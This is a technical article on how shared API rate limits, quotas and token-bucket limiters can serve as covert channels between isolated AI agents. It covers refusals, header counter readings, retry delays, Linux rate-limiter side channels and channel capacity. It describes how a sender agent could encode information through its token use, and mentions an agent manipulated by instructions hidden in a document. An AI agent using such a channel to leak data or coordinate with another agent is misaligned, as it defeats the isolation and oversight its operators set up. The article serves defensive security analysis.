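# Shared API rate limits and quotas as covert channels between AI agents

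## Rate limits, quotas and covert channels

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. At each step, the agent calls the model through the provider's API, an interface for other programs, using a key that identifies the paying customer. Providers limit each customer's requests per minute, tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) and monthly spending. Agents on the same account share these limits, so each agent's use leaves less for the others.

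Suppose a company runs two agents, one that summarizes confidential contracts for its legal department and one that answers questions from the public on its website. To keep the contents of the contracts off the website, the company isolates the agents by giving them separate machines, files and API keys. But both keys belong to the same organization, and the provider counts both agents' requests toward the same limit. When the contract agent works through a long document, the provider may start rejecting the website agent's requests, and the website agent can then infer that something else on the account is busy. If the contract agent can choose when to make its requests, it can, in principle, use their timing to send information to the website agent. Security researchers call a path like this a *covert channel*. How much it matters depends on the details of how the provider counts usage.

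### The token bucket

An API's *limiter* counts usage and determines whether to admit a request. A common design is the *token bucket*, which network engineers used for internet traffic well before anyone metered language models. Its "tokens" are abstract permits, not pieces of text, so they are called "units" here. Heinanen and Guerin (1999), in *A Single Rate Three Color Marker*, set out the rule for a pair of token buckets that sort network packets. Each bucket starts full and gains units at a steady rate until it reaches its maximum. If a bucket holds at least as many units as a packet has bytes, the packet removes that many units. Otherwise the bucket is unchanged.

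For an API, let *B* be the capacity of the bucket, *r* the number of units it gains per second, and *c* the cost of a request. If *x* units remained after the last request and *t* seconds have gone by since, the bucket now holds

min(*B*, *x* + *rt*)

units. The limiter admits a new request if this number is at least *c*, and subtracts *c* from it. If the number is smaller than *c*, the limiter refuses the request and subtracts nothing.

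Take a bucket with *B* = 10 and *r* = 2, and let the company's two agents share it:

| Time | Units in the bucket | Request | Outcome | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | contract agent, cost 7 | admitted | 3 |
| 1 s | 5 | website agent, cost 4 | admitted | 1 |
| 2 s | 3 | website agent, cost 4 | refused | 3 |
| 3 s | 5 | website agent, cost 4 | admitted | 1 |

If the contract agent had stayed idle, the website agent would have had 10, 8 and 6 units available at its three attempts, and the limiter would have admitted them all. The refusal at two seconds is entirely due to what the contract agent did two seconds earlier.

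Over any *T* seconds the bucket admits at most *B* + *rT* units, so it allows short bursts while limiting the long-run average to *r*. An empty bucket refills after *B*/*r* seconds without requests, which is five seconds in the example, and a full bucket holds no trace of earlier requests. *EC2 API throttling*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 20 per second for most calls that only read information about rented servers, so those buckets also refill in five seconds.

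A *rate limit* caps requests or tokens over a short period, usually a minute. *Quota* is a broader term for any metered allowance, including daily or monthly caps on use or spending. Token buckets refill continuously, but use counted against a monthly quota accumulates until the quota resets. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as of December 2026, an organization that reaches its monthly spending cap loses access until midnight UTC on the first of the next month, unless it obtains a higher cap sooner. So when an agent exhausts a per-minute limit, the effect may fade within seconds or a minute, but if it exhausts a monthly quota on the tenth, the effect can last three weeks.

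### How the Claude and OpenAI APIs meter use

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models by organization and sets its limits at that level too. An organization can divide itself into workspaces, for instance one for each project or team. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, as of November 2026, every request runs in one workspace and can reach only that workspace's files and other resources. The company in the example could therefore put its agents in separate workspaces and be confident that neither can open the other's uploaded files. The agents would still share the organization's rate limit, however. A workspace has that limit by default, and although an administrator can set a lower one for it, the organization's limit still applies to the combined use of all its workspaces.

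OpenAI likewise sets its limits per organization and per project, not per user. OpenAI's *Error codes* advises customers who hit a limit to check what the rest of their team is using, because that usage also counts toward the limit. The advice is meant for honest colleagues who use up each other's quota, but a covert channel needs the same dependence between users.

Anthropic keeps separate per-minute counts of requests, input tokens (the text sent to the model) and output tokens (the text it writes) for each class of model. OpenAI counts requests and keeps one combined count of input and output tokens. Both companies raise the limits as a customer moves up through usage tiers. The table gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026 and the figures that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists for that model in October 2026.

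| Model and usage tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start (lowest standard tier) | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Scale (highest standard tier) | 13,000 | 4,000,000 input, 800,000 output |
| GPT-6 Astra, Build (lowest paid tier) | 5,000 | 1,000,000 combined |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow (highest paid tier) | 15,000 | 40,000,000 combined |

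These request limits are probably too high for two agents to interfere with each other, but the token limits are easier to reach. An agent working on a long document may send 10,000 tokens of new text with each request. Fifty such requests in a minute exhaust the Start tier's input limit while using only about one percent of its request limit.

Moving the agents to different models does not always separate them, because some models share a rate limit. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one limit, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 share another, and OpenAI has "shared limits" for some model families.

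The amount *c* that a request counts against the limit also depends on more than the length of its text. The Claude API's limiter estimates the input at the start of a request, corrects the estimate as the request runs, and counts output as the model produces it. Input that the API can read from its cache, because the customer sent the same text shortly before, generally doesn't count against the rate limit. OpenAI counts either an estimate based on the number of characters in the request or the maximum answer length the caller has asked for, whichever is larger. A request that allows a long answer but gets a short one can therefore count as much as one that gets the long answer. Unsuccessful requests also count toward OpenAI's per-minute limit, whereas under the textbook rule a refused request uses none of the allowance, so an agent that keeps retrying continues to use the allowance without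 getting any work done.

The published figures also don't fully specify the bucket. Anthropic confirms that it uses the token bucket algorithm, with continuous refill instead of a reset at fixed intervals, so a limit of 4,000 requests a minute means a refill of about 67 a second. But Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 a minute as one request per second, so the advertised figure determines *r* but gives little information about *B*. OpenAI's guide to rate limits does not name its algorithm, and the sample values it gives as illustrations are inconsistent. In one sample, a customer has 59 of 60 requests left and will have all 60 again in one second, which fits a token bucket. In another, 16 of 150,000 tokens are missing and the full allowance is six minutes away, which is far too long for a bucket refilling at 150,000 a minute. A designer who needs to know how long one agent's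 use remains detectable would have to measure it.

An agent learns about the state of the limiter in two ways. One is the *refusal*, an error with the HTTP status 429. On the Claude API, it comes with a description of the limit that the customer exceeded and, usually, the number of seconds to wait before retrying. The same status can have different causes. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists a temporary rate limit, an empty prepaid balance, and a spending or usage limit, which an agent can distinguish only by the details of the error. Some refusals have also included the current rate. A sample in OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* gives a limit of 20 a minute and a current rate of 24.

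The other is the *counter reading*. Providers attach headers, short fields of data about the exchange, to their ordinary responses. Some of these headers give the size of each limit, the allowance that remains and the time until it is full again. Anthropic rounds the remaining tokens to the nearest thousand and mentions no rounding for the remaining requests. OpenAI's sample reading of 149,984 tokens is evidently exact. Both companies provide these figures so that a client can slow down before it hits the limit. The figures also let a client see how much of the allowance is left without hitting the limit, and on a shared account that amount reflects everybody's use.

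### The confinement problem

The worry that metering might leak information is much older than language models. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data that the customer does not want the program's owner to see. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot pass the data on. Lampson pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

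In Lampson's simpler examples, a service leaks a customer's data by remembering it until the service's owner next calls, writing it to a file the owner can read, or sending the owner a message. An operating system can forbid all of these. The example most relevant to API accounts is the bill. The owner must receive a copy to get paid, and the service can choose an amount that encodes something about the data. Lampson estimated that if the customer restricts the form of the bill, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits". For instance, a bill in whole dollars from $1 to $1,000 has 1,000 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 1,000, or just under 10, bits, and eliminating the leak entirely takes more far-reaching measures.

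Lampson added that if a service's owner pays for the resources the service consumes, the amount consumed can also carry information, and that the solution is to have the customer pay. In the API setting, the company is the customer, the contract agent is the service, and the website agent corresponds to the owner. The company does pay for everything, but this solution fails because the website agent can partly observe the running totals of the account the company pays through.

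Lampson's general remedy, *masking*, lets the customer determine everything that goes into the bill, while the owner remains free to reject the job, as with a purchase order. This requires somebody to know what the right bill would be. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Lampson's setting to AI agents and considers a customer who can check only that the bill is roughly plausible. Such a customer can't rule out a leak, but can put an upper bound on it, which is the capacity of the channel times the number of messages through it. Companies that run agents are mostly in this position, I think unavoidably, because nobody can specify in advance how many tokens an agent should need to summarize a contract.

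Lampson had already recognized that some customers would accept a bound on the leak because full enforcement costs too much. *AgenticOS* (2026), which describes an operating system for AI agents, takes the same approach. It concedes that covert channels cannot be eliminated completely and aims to make those that remain slow and easy to monitor. It notes that agents can encode information in the timing of API calls or in whether they make a call at all. Rate limiting is one of its remedies and is sensible when each agent has its own limit, but a limit shared by several agents creates a new covert channel.

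### Covert channels, side channels and permitted communication

Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel. He reserved "covert" for paths not intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the speed of the whole system. The term has since broadened. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* describes covert channels as a way for two processes that aren't allowed to communicate to do so anyway, a few bits at a time, by affecting shared resources.

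The first covert channel Millen encountered used a disk quota. Millen had just proved mathematically that an experimental operating system kernel, built to keep processes with secret data apart from less trusted ones, obeyed the standard rules for who may read and write what. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained that a process at a high level of secrecy could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota, because the lower process could detect that the space had run out. The proof was sound, but the rules didn't cover how much space was left. A covert channel whose signal is whether a shared resource has run out is called a *resource-exhaustion channel*. The two agents on one API account could use the same kind of channel, with tokens per minute in place of disk space.

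The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), a US government manual for builders and evaluators of secure computers, collects several definitions of a covert channel. One counts any channel that results from the allocation of resources. Under the manual's preferred definition, a potential communication between two parties in the real system is covert if and only if the system's security policy forbids any communication between them.

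If the company lets its two agents exchange messages freely, their shared rate limit is not a covert channel, and there is little point in studying it. If it lets the website agent forward questions to the contract agent but forbids any reply, only the path from the contract agent to the website agent is covert. There is also little point in studying the rate limit if the policy forbids communication but both agents can write to the same folder, since an agent could pass on a secret more easily through the folder. Besides secrecy, the manual applies the same analysis to integrity, meaning the protection of a trusted program from input that it should not act on. For example, an agent that approves payments may hold no secrets, but the company may still need to know that an agent that reads strangers' emails cannot influence it.

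A *side channel* uses the same kind of path as a covert channel, but the source of the information does not cooperate. The usual example is a cryptographic operation that takes longer for some keys than for others, which can reveal its internal state to anyone who times it. Mondoo's *CWE 385*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this example under covert timing channels, so not everyone separates the two terms. The distinction is still useful. If the website agent notices that the account is unusually busy on the night before a merger, it has learned something from a contract agent that was only doing its job. This is a side channel, and it leaks whatever the workload happens to reveal. In a covert channel, the *sender*, the agent that alters the shared allowance, chooses what to convey, and the *receiver*, the agent that observes the effect, knows how to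 interpret it. This cooperation can let the receiver learn far more from the same few observations.

Hiding messages inside permitted communication is a separate problem, which Millen calls information hiding. The parties may communicate only about certain subjects, so they hide forbidden content in permitted messages, for example in the least significant bits of a picture. Two agents allowed to exchange status reports could do the same through their choice of words, but a monitor could at least read the reports. If the agents share only a rate limit, the monitor has no message to inspect, only a pattern of use that looks like ordinary work.

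### Storage and timing channels

The older literature divides covert channels into *storage channels* and *timing channels*, terms that still appear in security reviews. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. For example, one process can fill a disk and another can detect that it is full. In a timing channel, one process varies its own use of a resource, such as a processor, to change the response time that another observes.

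Gligor, the 1993 manual's primary author, kept the distinction between storage and timing channels only for consistency with the government's official criteria, and held that the two do not differ fundamentally in theory. The same channel can be either kind, depending on how the two parties agree on when one bit ends and the next begins. It counts as a storage channel if they use stored variables and as a timing channel if they use a clock. *An analysis of covert timing channels* (Wray, 1991) also questions the division and discusses channels with aspects of both.

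A token bucket can act as both a storage channel and a timing channel. Its level is a stored number that one agent can lower and another can read from a header, whether exact or rounded. But the level also rises by *r* units every second, so a reading means little unless the agent knows when it took it. An agent that never sees a header can still notice that its work takes longer when the software around it waits and retries after refusals. A monthly quota is much closer to pure storage, since its total changes only when somebody spends more or the month ends. Someone who reviews an account only for storage channels may hide the counter readings and miss the delays, while someone who looks only for timing channels may make the clocks less precise and leave an exact count of remaining requests in every response.

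## How one agent's spending becomes visible to another

Whichever label a reviewer prefers, the practical task is to find out whether one agent can signal to another through a shared allowance. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), gives a procedure for this. Most analysts at the time looked for covert channels case by case, with little assurance that they had found them all. Kemmerer wanted a method that would work on a plain English description of a system as well as on its code, and began with the minimum conditions for a channel. A storage channel has four:

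1. The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can make the attribute change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. Some mechanism starts the communication and keeps its steps in the right order.

The conditions for a timing channel are similar, but both parties also need a clock or another time reference, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver takes to detect something.

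On the company's API account, the shared attribute is the number of tokens left in the organization's bucket. The contract agent lowers this number every time it calls the model, so it needs no special access to send. The website agent can detect the change if the software around it passes on refusals, counter readings or delays. Starting the communication and keeping it in order is rarely an obstacle, because most agents can find out the time and, as Kemmerer notes, a second, slower channel can do the coordinating.

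An analyst can check access, alteration and detection by inspection. To show that the two parties could also coordinate, the analyst has to devise a scenario, which Kemmerer admits takes imagination. If a reviewer can't think of one, that is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

Kemmerer also says there is no channel if a process can sense only the changes it made itself. So an agent whose counter readings reflect only its own use cannot be a receiver, however detailed the readings are. Kemmerer also requires collusion, although the colluding party may be a malicious program whose user is unaware of it. A contract agent that followed instructions hidden in one of the contracts would fit that description.

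### A shared resource matrix for an API account

Kemmerer's matrix has a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation a process can perform. The analyst writes R where an operation references the attribute and M where it modifies it. The matrix splits resources into attributes because two processes may learn different things about the same resource. For example, one may learn only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. Similarly, a refusal from a rate limiter reveals that too few tokens remained, while a header reveals roughly how many remain.

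Here is a small matrix for an organization-level limiter, based on the Claude API. The entries in parentheses are indirect references.

| Attribute | Read a file | Send a request | Read the headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the agent's workspace | R | (R) | (R) |
| Text the agent is working on | M | R | (R) |
| Organization's remaining tokens | | R, M | R |
| Organization's spending this month | | R, M | (R) |
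| Organization's recent peak usage | | R, M | (R) |

Every agent's requests change the same three organization-wide figures, which the limiter checks each time an agent sends a request. The size of each request depends on the text the agent is working on.

Kemmerer finds the indirect references by computing the matrix's *transitive closure*. For each R in an operation's column, the analyst looks along the row for an M. Any attribute referenced by the operation that makes the modification also gets an R in the original column, and the analyst repeats this until nothing changes. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation references the password file and modifies a record of active users. A second operation that references only the record of active users now also gets an R for the password file, and the analyst has to check whether the record reveals anything about the passwords.

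In the matrix above, the headers depend on the remaining tokens, which depend on the requests that agents have sent. The size of a request depends on the text an agent is working on, and that text comes from files. The closure therefore puts an R in the top right-hand cell, which means the website agent's headers might reflect the contract files even though the agent cannot open them. An access-control review would have left that cell blank, although the R doesn't establish that anything leaks.

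The bottom row comes from a mechanism that the textbook token bucket doesn't have. According to Anthropic, the Claude API can refuse requests after a sharp increase in use, even if the organization is below its rate limit. It applies a *ramp limit*, which is the organization's highest recent per-minute use of the model plus a step. The ramp limit never rises above the rate limit or falls below a starting amount, and it comes back down after a quieter period. Heavy use by the contract agent therefore leaves fewer tokens for the website agent at the moment, but for some time afterwards it can let the website agent increase its own use more abruptly. The error message usually includes both the ramp limit and the step, and subtracting the step from the ramp limit gives the organization's recent peak, unless the ramp limit is at its minimum or maximum.

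The matrix is only as complete as the description it is built from. Kemmerer warned that an English description cannot reveal every channel and recommended repeating the analysis on the code, which customers of Anthropic or OpenAI don't have. Kemmerer also assumed a single processor with one active process at a time. A provider handles many requests at once, so two agents that call at almost the same moment can't be sure whose request reached the limiter first. This uncertainty makes a channel noisier but doesn't remove it.

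### Refusals, counter readings and delays

A refusal is the coarsest of the three observations, because it shows only that the bucket held fewer units than the request needed. It is also expensive to cause. Suppose the bucket holds one full minute's allowance at Claude Fable 5.2's lowest standard limit, 500,000 input tokens per minute. For the limiter to refuse a 4,000-token request from the website agent, the other agents would have to use more than 496,000 tokens, plus another 8,333 for every second they take, since the bucket keeps refilling. The company pays for all of these tokens, and cheaper cached text generally doesn't count toward the limit. Every other agent that shares the limit would get refusals too, which somebody would probably notice.

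The details that come with a refusal can make it more informative. Anthropic uses different error codes for the ramp limit and the monthly spending cap. If a company has set its own spending limit, the Claude API returns status 400 instead of 429, and the message differs depending on whether the limit belongs to one workspace or the whole organization. An agent that receives the full message can therefore tell which of the two has reached its limit. OpenAI's older sample error also included the current rate, which is effectively a counter reading.

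A counter reading shows usage even when the quota hasn't run out. With the same 500,000-token limit, rounding to the nearest thousand leaves 501 possible readings. The website agent can get a reading with each ordinary response, without making extra requests. It can account for its own requests, but it can't tell from the number alone which of the other agents used the rest.

Readings go out of date quickly, though. A request of 10,000 tokens lowers the rounded figure by ten steps, but the bucket regains those tokens in 1.2 seconds. The effect of spending 250,000 tokens lasts 30 seconds. High limits make refusals rare, but they also make small changes fade sooner, so a receiver that calls the model once a minute would miss most of what happens between calls.

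An agent may also see a different counter from the one the evaluator expects. Anthropic's headers for combined tokens show whichever limit is currently most restrictive, so agents in a workspace that has exceeded its own limit see the workspace's figures. Anthropic describes this only for the combined headers, so a designer would need to test which counter each of the separate headers for input and output tokens reflects.

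Many refusals appear only as delays because client libraries, the packages most programs use to call an API, retry refused requests automatically. Anthropic's *Python SDK* retries a refused request twice by default, waiting longer the second time, and raises an error only if the last attempt fails. OpenAI's Python library has the same default. In one release of that library, the first wait was half a second and the maximum was eight seconds. If each wait is double the one before, two retries add about 1.5 seconds. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* lists up to four retries for its Python library, with a first wait of about a second and a maximum of 60 seconds. If those waits also double, four retries add about 15 seconds.

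A delay of 1.5 seconds is hard to recognize because a model's response time can vary by more than that with the length of its answer. A delay of fifteen seconds is easier to notice, but its cause is ambiguous because the same libraries also retry after timeouts, lost connections and server errors. A delay is therefore the least reliable of the three observations, but it also requires the least access. A visitor with no access to the account can observe it, because they wait through the retries to get the website agent's answer.

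### What reaches the model

An obvious objection is that a language model never receives a header or an HTTP error, because other software sends the request, reads the response, handles any errors and passes only the useful part to the model as text. If this is always so, the website agent's model can't be a receiver, whatever the provider puts in its responses.

The objection is right about the simplest agents, but an agent consists of more than a model. There is the software that surrounds the model and calls it, and often there is also code that the model writes and runs. They can observe different things:

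| | Refusals | Counter readings | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | yes | yes, if it keeps the headers | yes |
| Code that the agent runs | if it can call the API | if it can call the API | if it has a clock |
| The model | if the software reports them as text | if the software copies them into text | if its text includes the time |

The software that runs an agent receives the full API response but often discards most of it. In Anthropic's library, an ordinary call returns the model's message, and a developer who wants the headers has to request the raw response. A typical program doesn't, so it never sees the rate-limit counters in those headers. It also misses brief rate-limit refusals, because the library automatically retries a refused call up to two times.

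The defaults in the surrounding software protect much less if the agent can run its own code. Code with an API key and a network connection to the provider can use the same library. Both companies document how to change the number of retries or turn them off, and Anthropic documents how to read the headers. Developers need these ordinary features to manage busy applications. Whether the agent's code can reach the API therefore matters more to an evaluator than how carefully the surrounding software handles errors, although code without a key can still measure how long things take.

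The model receives only what the software writes into its input, which can include notice of a rate limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, retries temporary failures, including temporary 429s, up to ten times while showing the user a countdown. But Claude Code can also start subagents to work on parts of a task. If a subagent stops because it has reached a usage limit, the main agent can receive an error reporting this. If the subagent had already written some text, the main agent gets that text, marked as incomplete.

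Claude Code's auto mode is a more direct case. In this mode, a classifier model decides whether the agent may carry out an action without asking the user. If the classifier is unavailable, the message that Claude Code shows to both the user and Claude can include a reason in parentheses, such as "rate-limited". Before version 2.1.229, the message never included a reason. The change gives people and models a better idea of what went wrong, but it also lets the model learn about a limit that the software did not previously disclose.

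OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, normally lets the client library handle short waits after a rate-limit refusal. If the provider asks for a wait of more than 60 seconds, OpenClaw has the library report the error immediately so that OpenClaw can switch to other credentials or a fallback model. An observer might then notice a change of model instead of a delay.

The objection also doesn't account for the sender, since the contract agent can use up tokens without receiving any headers or errors. Its model influences how many documents the agent reads, how many steps it takes and how much it writes, all of which uses tokens from the shared allowance. Hiding errors from the contract agent would therefore not stop it from sending. The company would have to examine what the website agent and any ordinary programs on the same account can observe, because a receiver doesn't need to contain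 a language model.

### Linux's limit on challenge ACKs

A well-documented case from the Linux kernel shows how much a shared limiter can reveal to an attacker. It involves TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic as numbered streams of data between two computers. An attacker who can't see a connection can still send packets with a forged return address. If the attacker guesses the right numbers, these packets can break the connection or insert false data into it.

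A 2010 specification, RFC 5961, made this harder. Under it, a computer that receives certain suspicious packets replies with a *challenge ACK*, which asks the other end to confirm what happened. The specification also recommended limiting the number of challenge ACKs a computer sends, to save processing time and bandwidth. Linux adopted it in 2012, with a limit of 100 challenge ACKs per second shared by all of the computer's connections.

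Cao, Qian and colleagues, in *Off-Path TCP Exploits* (2016), found that this counter revealed the connections. To check whether a client is connected to a server, an attacker sends the server a packet that appears to come from the client. If the connection exists, the server sends the client a challenge ACK and has 99 left for that second; otherwise, it still has 100. The attacker can't see what the server sent to the client, but can open an ordinary connection to the same server and provoke challenge ACKs on it until they stop coming. If the attacker receives only 99, the server must have sent one to somebody else, whereas 100 means the client isn't connected.

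With other kinds of forged packet, the same count revealed whether the attacker had guessed numbers in the right range, and eventually the numbers themselves. The server never published its counter, but the attacker worked out the exact value by using up whatever was left. Someone willing to exhaust a limit can therefore still get a precise reading from a limiter without counter headers. On an API account, the receiver's requests would cost money and disrupt the other agents, whereas small network packets cost next to nothing.

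Cao and colleagues tried the attack ten times on remote-login connections to each of eight Amazon servers around the world. It succeeded 97% of the time and took an average of 44.3 seconds. They also tried to break connections between their own relay and 40 others in Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by routing traffic through volunteers' computers. Sixteen of the relays seemed not to be vulnerable, perhaps because firewalls dropped the forged packets. On the other 24, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time and took an average of 51.1 seconds. When the researchers added browsing and file downloads on five relays, the success rate fell to 77% because the numbers they were trying to guess kept changing.

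These success rates probably don't carry over to an API account. Honest traffic seldom triggers a challenge ACK, so hardly anything except the attack changed the Linux counter. The main source of noise was packet loss, which made the count too low. The researchers repeated doubtful measurements and designed some probes so that only an odd count could be valid, which let them recognize many of the errors. In contrast, honest agents draw on an API allowance all day, and any of them could have used a missing 10,000 tokens.

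This was a side channel, since neither the client nor the server was trying to send the attacker information. The server was following the specification, and the attacker had to guess the answer, spending most of the time searching some four billion possible sequence numbers. A cooperating sender makes that search unnecessary, because it already has the secret and can lower the counter by as much as it chooses. The Linux counter reset every second, so a cooperating pair could have used each second for a new observation. They could also have repeated transmissions when noise interfered, though this would have slowed them down.

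Linux already had a partial defence when the researchers tested it. Since version 4.0, released in April 2015, it had also limited challenge ACKs on each connection separately, which in theory should have isolated the attacker's connection from the victim's. But the new limit did not cover most packets that contained data, because the developers had faulty equipment in mind, not an adversary. Even when the limit applied, it did not isolate the connections, because each challenge ACK still counted toward the global limit and the attacker could still find 99 left instead of 100.

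### From a random limit to no shared limit

Cao and colleagues preferred to eliminate the global counter and give each connection its own separate counter. The drawback was that a computer with many connections could then send any number of challenge ACKs in total, though the researchers knew of no evidence that this would be a problem in practice. Their second choice was to add noise by randomly changing the limit.

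The kernel's developers first added noise to the limit. In July 2016, before the paper came out, a patch by Dumazet (2016), a Google engineer, raised the default limit from 100 to 1,000 and randomized it, so that the kernel picked a new limit between 500 and 1,499 each second. An attacker who received one fewer challenge ACK than before could no longer conclude anything from the difference.

Cao replied the same day, saying the attack was now much harder but still possible with enough bandwidth. The noise had a known range, and an attacker could create a difference larger than that range. Sending 1,500 copies of a correct guess within a second would use up any limit the kernel could have picked, so the attacker would receive no challenge ACKs, compared with at least 500 after a wrong guess. A cooperating sender could produce an equally large difference without guessing.

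Cao asked whether removing the global limit would be better. Dumazet considered the attack a small nuisance compared with the storms of repeated messages that had troubled real servers before Linux had any limit, and said that people worried about tampering should encrypt their connections. But Dumazet also proposed effectively removing the shared limit by relying on the limits for individual connections and setting the global one too high to ever apply.

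*Handling of TCP ACK throttling* (Velvindron, 2018), a proposal to the body that publishes internet standards, likewise recommended a separate limit for each connection instead of one shared across the system, with optional randomization. Operators still waiting for an update could raise the global limit as far as possible. The proposal expired in March 2019.

In August 2022, Dumazet (2022) wrote a patch that turned the shared limit off by default, calling the change long overdue. The kernel's source code now sets the limit to the largest number the variable can hold and treats this value as "unlimited". At that value, the kernel skips the shared counter and relies on the limits for individual connections. An administrator can still turn the shared limit on, but it then covers only one network namespace, a separate copy of the system's networking that a container might use. The patch also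 added a warning to the kernel's documentation that the limit can allow side-channel attacks and "probably should not be enabled". The version merged into the kernel on September 1, 2022 has the same default and warning (Dumazet, 2022).

Linux removed its shared limit on challenge ACKs six years after adding noise to it. Removal was practical only because a challenge ACK is tiny and each connection had its own limit by then. Anthropic and OpenAI limit each organization's use because computing capacity is scarce and expensive, so a company can divide its allowance among its agents but can't remove the overall limit.

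### The ICMP limit behind SAD DNS

Linux had a similar problem with ICMP, the protocol that computers use to report, for example, that a packet has arrived at a closed port. The kernel limits these reports in two ways, with one limit for each destination address and another for the whole computer. In 2020, researchers showed in an attack known as SAD DNS that the computer-wide limit could reveal which port a DNS server was using for a query. (DNS servers look up the numerical addresses of websites, and an attacker who knows the port has a much better chance of planting a false answer.)

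The limit for each address should have slowed the attack to one port per second. But checking that limit took a relatively large amount of computation, so the kernel checked the computer-wide limit first. Dumazet (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that the computer-wide counter went down even if the per-address limit then stopped the report from going out. The attacker could therefore test 1,000 ports per second by finding out how far the shared counter had fallen, without needing to receive the reports.

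The first fix was again to add noise. In 2020, Dumazet randomized what the patch calls a "predictable token bucket limiter". Four years later, Keyu Man, one of the researchers, reminded the developers that the limiter still allowed side-channel attacks, as Dumazet acknowledges in the patches that followed. These reversed the order of the two checks, so that a report that exceeds its address's limit no longer affects the shared counter. They also gave each network namespace its own counter. Kicinski (2024) merged them into the kernel's networking code.

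The same mistake is easy to make on an API account. Many companies run a gateway, a server that applies limits and routes requests, between their agents and the provider. If the gateway subtracts a request from the company-wide allowance before it checks the agent's own limit, an agent that has used up its limit can keep lowering the shared counter with requests that never reach a model, without paying for tokens. The company can fix its gateway by checking the agent's limit first, but it can't change the order in which the provider applies project and organization limits. Because OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests too, a customer would have to test whether a request that exceeds a project's limit also counts against the organization's.

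## How many bits the channel can carry

In Kemmerer's matrix, a path that leaks one bit a month gets the same entry as one that leaks a thousand bits a second. To tell them apart, an analyst estimates the channel's *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Choosing among *n* equally likely possibilities conveys log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two conveys one bit.

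Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), applied this idea from Shannon's information theory to computers with several users. Millen divides time into *trials*, each of which ends when the receiver observes something. On the company's API account, a trial would end whenever the website agent gets a response or a refusal. Let *X* be everything the sender did during the trial and *Y* what the receiver then observes. The information that passes is

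*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

*H*(*Y*), the entropy of *Y*, measures how uncertain the observation is beforehand. *H*(*Y*|*X*) measures the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew what the sender had done. The mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the first quantity minus the second, and the capacity is its largest value over all the ways the sender could behave. Taking the maximum makes the capacity a property of the system. It is also the cautious choice, since a malicious program may have been written to use the channel well.

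This gives bits per trial, and converting it to bits per second requires knowing how often the receiver checks. If it checks very often, the sender has usually done nothing since the last check. If it checks rarely, each observation may carry more, but the rate per second falls toward zero. Analysts still measure in bits per period. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), on containing systems whose connections change over time, applies this measure to agents and notes that an agent able to start other agents multiplies the figure by the number it starts per period.

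### Counting the possible transmissions

For refusals, the useful method is the one Millen published two years later, which Gligor sets out in the 1993 manual. It assumes that the channel has no noise, that only the sender and receiver are active, and that they need no time to coordinate. These assumptions raise the estimated capacity, so the result is an upper bound for a real channel.

Let *N*(*t*) be the number of different sequences of observations that last exactly *t* seconds. A sender who can bring about any one of them conveys log₂ *N*(*t*) bits, so over a long period the capacity is

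*C* = lim log₂ *N*(*t*) / *t*.

Suppose a refused request comes back after one second and an admitted one after two, because the model has to write an answer. Every sequence then begins either with a refusal, which leaves *t* − 1 seconds to fill, or with an admission, which leaves *t* − 2. Therefore

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 2).

The counts for one second, two seconds and so on are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the Fibonacci numbers. There are 89 sequences of ten seconds, which is 6.5 bits or 0.65 bits per second. To find the long-run rate, suppose that *N*(*t*) grows like *x*ᵗ. Substituting this and dividing by *x*ᵗ gives

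*x*⁻¹ + *x*⁻² = 1,

whose positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second.

If refusals and admissions were equally frequent, each observation would carry one bit and take 1.5 seconds on average, for a rate of 0.67 bits per second. The capacity is slightly higher because a sender can produce the quicker outcome more often, about 62% of the time. Its value matches an older result by Millen, who proved that a scheduler that gives each user a turn in rotation can leak at most log₂ 1.618 bits per turn, according to *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (2013).

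The bound depends on how long the slower outcome takes, though less than one might expect. If a client library's retries stretch a refusal to 15 seconds while an admitted request still takes two, the equation becomes *x*⁻¹⁵ + *x*⁻² = 1 and the capacity falls to 0.16 bits per second. Using the two outcomes equally often would give only 0.12 bits per second.

A token bucket carries far fewer bits than these bounds allow, because the sender can't switch it between full and empty at will. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so using up a full bucket of 500,000 tokens costs $4. Keeping it empty costs another $4 a minute. A Start-tier organization may spend $500 a month, so it could empty a full bucket to cause a refusal at most 125 times a month.

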